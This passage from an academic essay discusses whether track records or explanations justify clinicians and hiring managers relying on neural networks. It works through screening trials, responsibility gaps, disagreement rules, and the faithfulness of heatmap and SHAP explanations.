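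Even so, MASAI supports London's argument. The radiologists had no explanation of why the network assigned a particular score, and the women did at least as well as those screened without the network. The marks on the images showed radiologists where to look, which helps somewhat in checking an output, but they didn't explain how the network had weighted its findings.

The trial justifies a way of working in which a radiologist still reads every mammogram. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that reliability in general belongs to a person and a system together. When a robot's display reads "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits stays cautious. The same output therefore leads only the second operator to reliable beliefs. By this reasoning,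 MASAI's results are a track record for trained radiologists using a particular network under a particular rule, and they provide little evidence about what would happen if any of the three changed.

### Will past success continue?

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, gives a reason to think a network's past success is weaker evidence than a drug's. Developers usually test a network on cases held back from training but drawn from the same source. They can often produce many versions that do equally well on such a test but behave very differently in use. Unusual cases are also more common in many real settings than in test data. Nobody can read the rules a network has learned, so nobody can predict which version will fail, or on which patients.

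Duede then asks whether people can trust a network for the same reasons that they trust instruments, simulations and experts. A thermometer is reliable because mercury expands in the same way wherever it is heated. Seventeenth-century astronomers could rely on telescopes without understanding refraction, because the physical process worked regardless. A computer simulation is reliable because people know which equations it solves and when its method of solving them works. An expert is reliable because she has good reasons for what she says. A network has no physical process connecting the disease to the score, no principles that anyone has been able to state, and no reasons of its own. Duede concludes that trust in a network needs a new kind of justification.

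His argument weakens London's comparison, although he doesn't discuss drugs in these terms. Paracetamol is like the thermometer because it works through a physical process, even if nobody fully understands that process. A new brand of scanner may well change the network's output for a scan, but it won't change what paracetamol does in the body.

This is a good reason to test networks more widely than drugs, but a track record still has value. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on networks. His criticism applies mainly to tests on data like the training data, and a trial in working clinics is much better evidence. Drugs can also work less well outside the group in which researchers tested them, so doctors pay attention to who took part in a trial.

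Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, thinks that even real reliability is not enough. He considers a hospital that trains a network to detect Covid-19 on chest X-rays. The X-rays of infected and uninfected patients come from different collections, which also differ in how much space there is above the patients' shoulders, and the network partly uses this difference to tell the two groups apart. Even if the network does well in practice, Vandenburgh thinks a correct answer from it is like the right time read off a stopped clock, which is true only by luck. He argues that for the hospital to trust the network, its users must be able to know that the outputs are correct. This requires each belief they form from an output to be "safe", meaning that it could not easily have been wrong. If a network mistakes SARS, another lung infection, for Covid-19, its diagnoses could still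 be safe where SARS is very rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses of Covid-19 would be unsafe, because a patient diagnosed with Covid-19 could easily have had SARS instead.

Reliabilists reply that the network's use of the space above the shoulders matters only if it leads to mistakes. Good testing should reveal any such mistakes, and if there are none, it is hard to say what harm the network has done. Vandenburgh partly agrees. He describes a simple model whose answer is always right even though its calculation includes an irrelevant quantity, and he counts its outputs as safe.

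His condition also fits the physician's case poorly. The network estimates only a 15% chance that the patient has cancer. If she had to know that the nodule was cancer before acting, she could never order a biopsy, because the purpose of a biopsy is to find out. She can still ask whether the estimate would have been very different if the patient had lain at a slightly different angle or the hospital had used another scanner. Developers can check by varying the angle and scanner and running the network again. Heatmaps may help them decide what to vary, as they did in the Covid-19 example. Explanations used this way help the people who test the network, and the physician does not need to see them.

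### What the numbers imply when physician and network disagree

A track record seems most useful when the physician would have decided differently. Suppose that each patient either should or should not have a biopsy, that the network gets this right 90% of the time and the physician 80%, and that their errors are independent. For every 100 patients, the results would be:

| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
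|---|---|---|
| Network right | 72 | 18 |
| Network wrong | 8 | 2 |

The physician and the network disagree about 26 patients, and the network is right about 18 of them, or 69%. If the physician knows nothing else that bears on the case, she'll be right more often by deferring to the network. But she would then be wrong about the eight patients she had judged correctly.

Now suppose that the patient belongs to a group for which the network is right only 70% of the time, while the physician is still right 80% of the time. They disagree about 14 + 24 = 38 patients in every 100, and the network is right about only 14 of them, or 37%. She should now prefer her own judgement. In general, if n is the network's accuracy and p the physician's, the network is right in this share of disagreements:

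n(1 − p) / [n(1 − p) + p(1 − n)]

This is more than half exactly when n is greater than p. The choice therefore depends on which of them is better with patients like this one, which an overall figure can easily obscure. For example, if one patient in ten belongs to the difficult group, the network could be right 90% of the time overall but only 70% of the time for that group and about 92% for everyone else.

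Whether the physician and the network make errors independently matters less. If they tend to fail on the same difficult scans, they disagree less often, and the network is right in a larger share of their disagreements. If the network is 90% accurate overall and the physician 80%, the network is right in at least two-thirds of their disagreements, however their errors overlap.

However, acting on the less probable answer is sometimes better. Suppose the network classifies a nodule as benign and the physician thinks it is cancer. If half of such nodules are cancers, and each of them is as accurate on cancers as on benign nodules, she has a 31% chance of being right. That is far above the 10% threshold for a biopsy in the earlier example, so she should order one even though the network is probably correct. If only 15% of such nodules are cancers, her chance of being right falls to about 7%,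 which is below the threshold, so she should not order one.

A hospital can also avoid making a radiologist choose between deferring to the network and overruling it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the mammogram went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement outperformed conventional reading. Some philosophers argue that a person who disagrees with a network needs its reasons as well as the odds that it is right, but a second human opinion is sometimes easier to get than those reasons.

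### Who can answer for the track record?

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing an output, but argue that it can't morally justify a decision that seriously affects someone. Such a decision must be contestable, and someone must be accountable for it. A prisoner who gets a longer sentence because of a risk score cannot present extenuating circumstances to the model. The model can show that people in a large group are often rearrested, but not why this particular person would be. Smart and colleagues therefore want a "wrapper" of carefully designed and tested human processes around the output.

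A reliabilist can accept the wrapper. The patient doesn't need to argue with the network as long as he can argue with the physician, who can change her mind when he tells her he would refuse treatment. She can also give him a reason based entirely on the track record: about 15 of every 100 patients with scores like his had cancer, and finding those cancers early is worth the risk of a needle biopsy. Babic and colleagues defend this kind of justification, arguing that people can trust a reliable model without an explanation if the balance of benefits and harms from using it can be ethically justified. They think a patient near the bottom of a kidney queue should receive morally relevant reasons for his place, such as his need and his chance of surviving surgery, which a technical approximation of the model would not provide.

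But the patient may ask why the physician thinks he resembles those 100 people. The score is the only thing they obviously have in common. If he says his nodule looks like one his brother had, which turned out to be harmless, she can consider that herself, but she can't tell whether the network has already taken the same features into account. A track record lets her defend following the network in general, but it gives her much less to say to a patient who thinks the network is wrong about him. She may also have a legal duty to give reasons.

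She also cannot produce the track record herself. Theunissen and Browning argue that medical staff need an "institutional explanation" of why the people who built and deployed a system deserve their trust. It should cover the values behind the design, the clinicians' part in it, how the developers measured accuracy, and the arrangements for finding and correcting failures. They compare this with a surgical consent form, which reassures patients only because they already trust the training, licensing and professional oversight of surgeons. Similarly, an accuracy figure means little to a physician who has no reason to trust whoever produced it.

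Schmidt and Blatt would give much of this work to independent certifiers. Developers would have to list for the certifiers the system's main parts, the design choices behind them, the problems they foresee and what they have done about those problems. The proposal therefore still requires some openness about how the system works, but the physician doesn't have to study it herself. She already depends on drug regulators in much the same way.

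Babic and colleagues acknowledge that institutions may abuse people's trust and have more credibility than they deserve. A certifier also knows nothing about the physician's particular patient. It can justify using the network for adults with small nodules who were scanned on certain machines, but only the physician can notice that this patient has had part of a lung removed and that nobody tested the network on such people. She can rely on the institution for most of the justification, provided that it tells her clearly what the limits of that justification are.

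### What a track record has to show

The network's record must come from patients, equipment and staff similar to the physician's own. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. He credits it with success in the United States, but says that only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best judgement in South Korea and Denmark. (Disagreeing with local doctors doesn't prove that it was wrong, so a comparison of patients' outcomes would have been more informative.)

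The record must also show calibration, which means, for example, that about 15% of the patients who receive a score of 15% have cancer. Accuracy is a poor substitute because, as Vandenburgh points out, a model that misses nearly every case of a disease can still be right about most patients if only 2% of them have it.

Good calibration overall can conceal bad calibration in a subgroup. Suppose that 1,000 patients receive a score of 15% and 150 of them have cancer, so the score is accurate for the group as a whole. But 100 of the 1,000 grew up in a region where a common fungal infection leaves harmless scars on the lungs, and only six of those 100 have cancer. Of the other 900, 144 have cancer, or 16%. At a threshold of 10%, the software recommends biopsies for all 1,000, although the 100 should not have them because their actual risk is 6%.

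Small subgroups are also difficult to check. If the true cancer rate in a group is 15%, the number of cancers among 100 patients could easily be anywhere from about 8 to 22. A hospital might need years of results to discover that the network is wrong about a rare type of patient. Schmidt and Blatt argue that people need better evidence when a mistake would do more harm, so a record this limited might be good enough for recommending another scan but not a needle biopsy.

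Finally, someone has to keep the record up to date. Smart and colleagues recommend checking regularly that a model still fits the population it serves. If the hospital began to scan younger people who had smoked less, a network trained on older smokers might start to overestimate their risk. The checks must include patients who did not have a biopsy, for instance through later scans, or the hospital will never learn about the cancers the network missed.

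The software changes too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares two versions of the program MASAI used. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for the trial's version. Under MASAI's rule, the top score determines whether a second radiologist reads the mammogram, so changing versions also changes which mammograms get a second reading. A clinic that installs the new version can't assume it will get the trial's results, even though the higher percentage looks like an improvement.

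A Google system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, shows how poorly a good track record can predict performance in new conditions. According to Theunissen and Browning, it was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit and centred photographs. In real clinics, many photographs were dark, blurred or off-centre, and the system read them poorly or not at all, which made extra work for the nurses. Testing in ordinary clinics exposed this problem, which explanations of individual outputs would not have solved.

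## What reasons does a person need when the network disagrees with them?

A physician can learn from a track record how often a network is right, but not why its output differs from her own view of a particular patient. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that she often needs to know why, because without access to the reasons behind a recommendation, a person often cannot be morally responsible for how she responds to it. Responsibility here means moral accountability, which covers fair praise as well as blame.

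### The responsibility gap

Baum and colleagues imagine April, a Black woman who applies for a management job. If Herbert, the company's human resources manager, rejected her because of her race and gender, she could blame him and perhaps sue him. But if a fully automated system ranks her last for the same reasons and rejects her before anyone reads her application, no person at the company has rejected her, so there may be nobody she can fairly blame. Matthias named this the responsibility gap in 2004.

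There are two reasons to close the gap. The first is that the prospect of blame gives people a motive to decide carefully. The second is that people built, bought and installed the system that harmed April, so she, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, should be able to demand an apology or amends from someone.

She could try to blame the developers or the manager who bought the system, but so many people contribute to it that it is hard to say who is at fault for a bad result, and each of them can easily blame someone else. They may have had no way to foresee the error, since even a well-tested system can fail when an applicant has an unusual combination of features. They may also have done nothing wrong, because the fairest system anyone could build might still treat a few applicants unfairly.

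Baum and colleagues therefore usually want a human in the loop, meaning that the system recommends and Herbert decides. They make exceptions for low-stakes choices, such as which film to watch, and for some decisions that leave no time to hand control to a person, as in a self-driving car.

Putting Herbert in the loop gives April someone to blame, but that doesn't make it fair to blame him. If the developers are innocent because they could not foresee the error, Herbert may be innocent for the same reason. This is why the paper argues that he also needs an explanation.

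### What Herbert has to know

Many philosophers accept an epistemic condition on responsibility: a person is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing. What she knows depends on how one describes the action. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes her neighbour knows that she is turning on a light but has no way to know that she is electrocuting anyone. She is therefore responsible only for turning on the light.

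Suppose an independent body has accredited the hiring system, and Herbert has good reason to think it is unbiased. It recommends rejecting April because of her race and gender, and Herbert, unaware of this, rejects her. According to Baum and colleagues, he is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her. An explanation could change that. If it mentioned her university, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the university is a historically Black college and the postcode is in a mostly Black neighbourhood. He could then check how the system had ranked similar applicants. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if he already knows that such details can stand in for race.

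The epistemic condition excuses Herbert less often than this example suggests. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't know that she will hit a child, but she knows she is taking a risk, and people would blame her if she hit one. If Herbert knows that accredited systems sometimes discriminate and follows one without any checks, he is knowingly putting April at risk. Similarly, the physician who orders a biopsy at 15% knows that it will probably be needless, and she is fully responsible for taking that risk. The lack of an explanation fully excuses someone only if they had no reason to suspect a problem or no way to look into it.

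### The disagreement Herbert cannot resolve

In a second version of the story, Herbert reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most, earned excellent grades at Yale, speaks a foreign language and has worked abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive. The system leaves her out of its top three.

The system may have left April off its list because of a bug or a bias against women of colour. Or it may have detected a pattern that Herbert missed, that people with April's combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Herbert sees only the list, so without an explanation he can't tell whether the system is biased or better informed than he is. Baum and colleagues conclude that his choice is arbitrary either way, since he may wrong April by following the system or harm the company by overruling it.

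They turn this into a dilemma for any unexplained recommendation. The recommendation is pointless if Herbert agrees with it or has conclusive reasons of his own. If he disagrees and his reasons are inconclusive, it could improve his decision, but he doesn't know whether to follow it.

### Facts, and what they count for

Baum and colleagues want an explanation that would tell Herbert which information led to the recommendation, whether each item counted for or against April, and how strongly. They call these the system's motivating reasons, without claiming that the system is aware of them. Motivating reasons can be bad. A person who eats spinach because they mistakenly believe it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason, but no fact supports it. Herbert needs to know the system's motivating reasons so that he can check whether they are good.

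Herbert might find that he and the system disagree about a fact. If he thinks April has more experience than the other applicants and the system's data lists her as having less, he can reread her CV. Or he might find a disagreement of relation, where both have the same facts but treat them differently. Suppose both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. In the system's ranking, the bribe cancels the value of the degree and also counts against April's integrity. Herbert, who in this example has few scruples, discounts the degree too, but he thinks a rich and well-connected family would be useful to the company. He can't settle this by checking facts, because he has to decide whether connections are a good reason to hire someone.

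A simpler kind of explanation might not help him here. He could learn that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, and still not know whether the bribe only made the system disregard her degree or also counted against her.

The physician could disagree with her network in the same ways:

| Source of the disagreement | Example | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The network's software measures the nodule at 14 mm, and she measures it at 9 mm | Measuring it again |
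| A fact that only one side has | She has an older scan that the network never processed | A list of the network's inputs |
| What a fact indicates | The ragged edge raises the network's estimate, but she thinks an old infection caused it | Knowing how much the edge contributed, and evidence about similar scars |
| What matters more | The developers set the threshold at 10%, but the patient dreads a collapsed lung | The threshold, and a conversation with the patient |

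Only the disagreement about the ragged edge requires finding out how the network weighed the evidence. The developers could supply the measurement, the list of inputs and the threshold without explaining the network.

### Can track records settle it?

A reliabilist would say that Herbert's choice isn't arbitrary, because he can follow whichever judgment, his or the system's, is right more often about applicants like April. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that this sometimes reduces the problem, but they reply that the two records may be equally good and that in some jobs it is hard to establish a record at all. The second difficulty is serious in hiring, because rejected applicants, like refused borrowers, are missing from the outcome data. Equal records are less of a problem, because Herbert can then consider which mistake would be worse. Keeping April on the list might mean one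 more interview for the company, while dropping her might wrong her, so he has a reason to keep her even if he never learns why the system ranked her lower.

People may also fail to follow an AI with a good track record. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, then saw the output of an AI that was 86% accurate and could change their answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Their final answers were 53.9% accurate, compared with 55.5% for a group without the AI. An accurate system therefore doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, though the experiment doesn't show that explanations would have helped.

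Bias is harder to deal with. Buijsman reports Krishnan's argument that auditors can detect discrimination from the distribution of outcomes, and developers can correct it, without explaining the model. That can work well for large groups if the company records the relevant characteristics, but it may not work for small ones. Suppose a system shortlists 10% of all applicants but only 5% of equally qualified Black women. If 40 such women apply, it will shortlist about two instead of four. A fair system would shortlist two or fewer about 22% of the time, so an auditor couldn't tell the difference. An explanation that mentioned April's postcode might make Herbert suspicious after a single case, though he would still have to compare her with other applicants to find out whether he was right.

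The physician also cannot learn from two track records how to combine what she knows with the network's output. Suppose the network estimates a 15% chance of cancer, and she then obtains an older scan showing that the nodule has not grown in two years. Suppose also that, among patients with this score, benign nodules are five times as likely as cancers to remain stable for that long. The odds of cancer fall from 15:85 to 3:85, or a probability of about 3%, so she should not do the biopsy if the threshold is 10%. But if the network had already processed the older scan, and its estimates are accurate for patients with stable nodules, the 15% already accounts for the lack of growth, and lowering it would count the same evidence twice. The right decision depends on whether the network used the scan, which she cannot determine from the network's accuracy.

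Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, give a case in which values matter as well. A 75-year-old with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, because that worked best for similar patients. Dr Parker would rather monitor the patient, who is stable and worried about bleeding, and clinical guidelines leave the choice open. Knowing how often each has been right before would not help much, because their recommendations are based on different information and the better treatment depends partly on how the patient weighs a bleed against a clot. Pozzi and colleagues point out that Dr Parker could also choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither side had proposed. A person who only asks whether to defer or overrule would miss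 that option.

### Questioning a human expert

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, address the objection that it is unfair to expect more of a network than of radiologists, whose reasoning patients also cannot follow. They reply that experts can defend their diagnoses with evidence and medical theory, which other experts can challenge. When two equally qualified physicians disagree, each should become less confident. They can then exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they realise they need another test. A network of the kind Kempt and Nagel discuss responds to data, not to arguments. If a physician adjusts its settings until its output matches her diagnosis, it is no longer a check on her judgement.

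A physician judges a network mainly by its validation, much as a patient has to judge a radiologist mainly by her training and reputation. *The Deception of Certainty* connects conflicts between physicians and machines with the "novice/two-expert problem", in which someone without expertise has to choose between two experts. The comparison with patients is only partly fair, however, because the physician is one of the experts. She could use a colleague's reasons in a way that most patients could not, so she loses more when there is nobody to question.

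For example, she could ask a colleague whether he had seen the older scan, and he might change his mind when she showed it to him. His answers can be useful even if they are rationalisations. If he says he suspects cancer because of the ragged edge, she can look at the edge herself, whether or not it was what first made him suspicious. But she needs a truthful answer about the older scan, or she won't know whether he has already allowed for it. Some AI systems can now answer questions like these in fluent English, and may even revise a recommendation when a user objects, but this doesn't mean their answers are true.

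Clinicians disagree about how expert an AI is. In the interviews for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers on the Use* of AI tools for detecting melanoma, some compared consulting the AI to asking a colleague for a second opinion, but they differed on whether that colleague was more expert than they were, a peer or less expert. A patient interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* rejected the comparison because he thought a second opinion had to come from another person who had looked at the data. He thought an AI's output was more like a blood test.

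### Asking another physician

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement" under which a physician makes her own diagnosis and compares it with the network's. If they match, she needs to do nothing more. If they conflict, she must get a second opinion from another physician, whom she can question.

Kempt and Nagel support the rule with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. He disagrees with her but dies before he can explain why. Kempt and Nagel say that she may not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer bear responsibility for it. But she would have been responsible for the final diagnosis even if he had lived. It seems right that she shouldn't adopt his diagnosis without further thought, but his opinion is still evidence. She would be foolish to ignore it, and it might be a good enough reason to order another test.

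The rule could improve accuracy as well as accountability. In the earlier example, the physician and the network disagreed about 26 patients in every 100. If a second physician is as accurate as the first (80%) and makes errors independently, following the majority gives the right answer for about 21 of those 26 patients, compared with 18 if the first physician always defers to the network. The benefit would be smaller if the two physicians tended to make the same errors, as people with the same training often do.

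Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion takes time, which a patient with a clot in the lung may not have. The second physician might also recommend a third treatment, leaving Dr Parker with more disagreement. Even if the two physicians agree, they still don't know why the system's output was different. The delay matters less for most lung nodules, since a few days rarely make much difference to a slow-growing cancer. The other two objections still apply to nodules, but they are reasons to treat the second opinion as further evidence rather than as a ruling.

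The rule also depends on the physician reaching her own diagnosis before she sees the network's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that she might look at the network's diagnosis first and then arrive at one of her own to match it. They suggest designing the software so that it only responds to a diagnosis she has already made. A hospital could do this by hiding the 15% until she has recorded her view.

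### How much explanation is enough?

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that people can often judge an AI's decision from an explanation in everyday terms of beliefs and goals. When a council bans tall buildings, people need only hear that the councillors want to protect local parks and believe tall buildings would spoil them. As with Górski's judge, nobody expects an account of what went on in the councillors' brains. Zerilli thinks the same standard should normally apply to a machine that does a person's job.

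Zerilli borrows the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli means that describing a network as having beliefs is useful if the description is short enough to understand and predicts the network's outputs well, not that networks literally have beliefs. For example, a network that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending might "believe" that anyone over 21 whose offence rates above 8 out of 10 for seriousness is high-risk. If that were its only rule, anyone could predict that it would score an 18-year-old with an offence rated 7 as low-risk. A parole board could also consider whether the rule was sensible.

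Such an explanation doesn't have to describe the network's actual calculations. Zerilli would even see value in one that cites a prisoner's race when the network used his age and criminal record, as long as the explanation predicts the scores. The prisoner might learn from it that the scores put people like him at a disadvantage. But an official who took it literally might delete race from the data and expect that to fix the problem, even though the network never used race. Baum and colleagues ask for the information that actually contributed to a recommendation, which is a better standard for someone who has to correct an error or avoid counting evidence twice.

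Zerilli also recognises that a clear reason may leave people no better informed. If the network's estimate rose because of a blood result that nobody had linked to lung cancer, the physician would know the reason but not whether it was a good one. She would have to rely on the network's track record or wait for research on the link.

Others, including London, think careful testing can justify using a system's output without any explanation. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. Supporters add that explanations can mislead, because clinicians who see a highlighted area on a heatmap tend to assume the network responded to whatever they would have noticed there.

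Holm accepts that validation may sometimes be enough, but not when a clinician and a patient are supposed to decide together. He uses an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which an AI recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. She will want to know why this is likely to be better than the alternatives, and hearing that the AI is very accurate will not help her decide. That is a strong objection to relying on validation alone. But she needs to know how the treatments compare in survival, recurrence and side effects, and she may learn that better from clinical studies than from an account of how the network ranked the treatments.

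Buijsman similarly concludes that people must be able to explain the decision but not necessarily the AI. He would allow opaque systems to support a decision that a person can explain without mentioning them, but would avoid systems that leave people only checking outputs. A network that drew the physician's attention to a nodule she had overlooked would pass this test, because she could then assess the nodule herself. A network would fail if its 15% estimate were her main reason for a biopsy. The test is therefore easiest to pass when the physician least needs the network, and it rules out some uses in which a well-validated estimate would help her patients.

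### Does agreement need reasons too?

Under the rule of disagreement, the physician can stop once the network confirms her diagnosis. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, a reply to Kempt and Nagel, argue instead that the burden of proof is symmetrical. Their argument is reasonable, because a person and a network can easily both be wrong about the same patient. In the example with independent errors, the physician and the network agree on 74 of every 100 patients and are both wrong on only two of them. But if she also misjudges every patient that the network gets wrong, they agree on 90 and are both wrong on ten.

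Shared errors are especially likely when a network has learned from the decisions of people like its user. Suppose Herbert has undervalued Black women for years, and the company trains its hiring system on his past choices. Both he and the system rank April low. He takes this as confirmation, although the system's ranking largely reproduces his own opinion. Because they agree, he has no obvious reason to ask for an explanation, and no second manager looks at her application.

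Agreement with a recommendation can make people more confident, which is a problem for the claim by Baum and colleagues that a recommendation is pointless when the person already agrees with it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, one clinician who planned to give a patient fluids before trying a stronger drug said that the AI's prediction "made me more confident in my plan". Greater confidence is reasonable if the two opinions are independent, but if they share a bias it is harmful, because it may stop someone from looking further. Less often, clinicians who had no plan yet adopted the AI's. Their agreement is not evidence that the plan is right, because they had not formed an opinion of their own.

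Always requiring a full explanation would take up much of the time the network was supposed to save. The physician could instead find out where the developers got the diagnoses they used for training. If the diagnoses came from biopsy results and later scans, the network's agreement is stronger evidence than if they came from physicians who trained where she did. The hospital could also send a random sample of the cases where she and the network agreed to a colleague who has seen neither opinion. For a decision as serious as rejecting April or putting a needle into someone's lung, the person deciding should still be able to give good reasons that don't depend on the network's agreement.

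## Which explanations can a neural network give, and are they true to what it did?

Developers offer several methods that appear to give the item-by-item explanation that Baum and colleagues want. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what produced the output. The earlier heatmap was unfaithful because it highlighted the nodule's edge when the output depended on a label in the corner of the scan.

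### Heatmaps

The simplest heatmaps use gradients. For each pixel, the software calculates how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter (∂z/∂x, where z is the score and x the pixel's brightness), then colours the pixels with the largest values. This shows which pixels the score is sensitive to, but not necessarily which ones made it high. A pixel may have contributed a lot and still have a gradient near zero, because making it brighter would add nothing more.

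Grad-CAM, a popular method for medical images, instead uses the last stage of the network, after the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid. In a chest X-ray network that Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained for *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, the grid has 10 by 10 squares, with 1,024 numbers for each. Grad-CAM weights those numbers by their effect on the score, adds them up within each square, and colours the squares with positive totals. In networks of this type, the totals, including the negative ones, add up to the score apart from a constant and a scaling factor, so the map is an exact account of the final step. But it doesn't show how earlier layers produced the numbers, and each square depends on a much wider area of the image than it covers.

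A heatmap can look convincing without depending on what the network learned. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took a network that recognises objects in photographs, replaced its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, and redrew the heatmaps after each step. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but not predict, and compared their heatmaps with those of properly trained networks. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Those from two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely responded to the random weights. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in any picture and needs no training. On a lung scan, such a method would trace the nodule whatever the network had learned.

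This test is still in use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a checklist for researchers that includes reporting at least one result of this kind. When Chapagai and colleagues randomised the final layer of two networks, the new Grad-CAM maps had almost no correlation with the originals (0.03 and −0.13), so the method passed. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tests heatmaps from medical vision-language models, newer systems that process images and text together. It checks whether the heatmaps overlap a finding better than boxes placed elsewhere, whether they match radiologists' outlines, and whether hiding the highlighted patches changes the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one of these tests, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three.

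A map that passes the randomisation test depends on the weights, but it may still depict their effect incorrectly. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the method, compared its maps with the effect of hiding patches of each image. The average rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was higher than for the methods that existed then, but still weak.

Even a faithful map may be of little help in judging whether the output is right. Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network, the usual design for images, and a newer design, the vision transformer, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings that radiologists had also located, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network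 and 38.1% for the transformer. The radiologists scored 88.8%.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps could help identify false alarms, which made up about half to two-thirds of the findings the networks flagged. For each flag, they measured how much of the heat was concentrated in the chest rather than the shoulders or the image border. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were false. Keeping only the half with the most concentrated heat lowered this to 50.3%, while keeping the half with the most confident scores lowered it to 42.1%. At the NIH, selecting by heatmap slightly increased the share of false flags. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the disease, and that evidence is usually in the chest, as it is when the disease is present. The measure is crude because it ignores where in the chest the heat falls, and nobody tested how radiologists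 would use the maps.

A heatmap in the wrong place is also hard to interpret. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), two versions of a tumour classifier identified pituitary tumours with over 94% accuracy, yet the heatmap's hottest point lay inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. The networks may have used something outside the tumour, or the heatmaps may have misplaced what the networks used. The physician would face the same doubt if the heatmap highlighted an area beside the nodule.

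If the colour falls on the nodule, and the hospital has tested the method on this network, she can tell a review board that the area around the nodule contributed to the score. She can't say that the network responded to the ragged edge, because the colour could equally be there because of the nodule's size, its density or a blood vessel next to it.

### Dividing the credit among features

For inputs with names, such as nodule size or years of smoking, the best-known method is SHAP. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Suppose that only nodule size and smoking history matter, and the network gives these estimates:

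| Information about the patient | Estimated chance of cancer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| Nodule size only | 9% |
| Smoking history only | 7% |
| Both | 15% |

The credit each feature gets depends on which one the software adds first. If it adds size first, size raises the estimate by 4 points (from 5% to 9%) and smoking then raises it by 6. If it adds smoking first, smoking raises the estimate by 2 points and size then raises it by 8. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so size gets (4 + 8)/2 = 6 points and smoking gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4. These add up to the full 10-point rise from 5% to 15%.

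For n features, the credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the estimate when the software supplies only those features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Size alone adds 4 points and smoking alone adds 2, but together they add 10. The Shapley value splits the extra 4 points equally, so it credits size with 6 and smoking with 4. The physician can't tell from these credits that a large nodule adds more points to the network's output when the patient smokes.

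This problem grows with the number of features. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog at Columbia University, reports on a talk in which Ulrike Luxburg showed that SHAP describes a model exactly when its features act separately, which is when people need it least. In a deep network, each feature's credit is an average over a vast number of feature combinations. Just 30 features can form more than a billion sets.

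The credits measure influence, which may be medically unsound. If the second feature were the label in the corner of the scan instead of smoking history, and the four estimates stayed the same, the label would also get 4 points. The physician has to know for herself that smoking causes lung cancer and labels do not. Even for smoking, she would need clinical studies to judge whether 4 points is about right.

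The credits also depend on a baseline. Most networks need a value for every input, so "without smoking history" really means that the software substitutes the smoking history of a reference patient, or averages over several. Changing the reference patient changes the credits, although the network and its 15% stay the same:

| Reference patient | Reference estimate | Credit for size | Credit for smoking |
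|---|---|---|---|
| Typical nodule, typical smoking history | 5% | 6 | 4 |
| Typical nodule, smoked as much as this patient | 7% | 8 | 0 |
| Nodule as large as this patient's, typical smoking history | 9% | 0 | 6 |

All three rows are correct answers to different questions. The second row explains why this patient's risk is higher than that of other heavy smokers, and smoking can't explain that difference. The physician can therefore say that size accounts for 6 of the 10 points separating her patient from a typical one, provided she says who the typical patient is.

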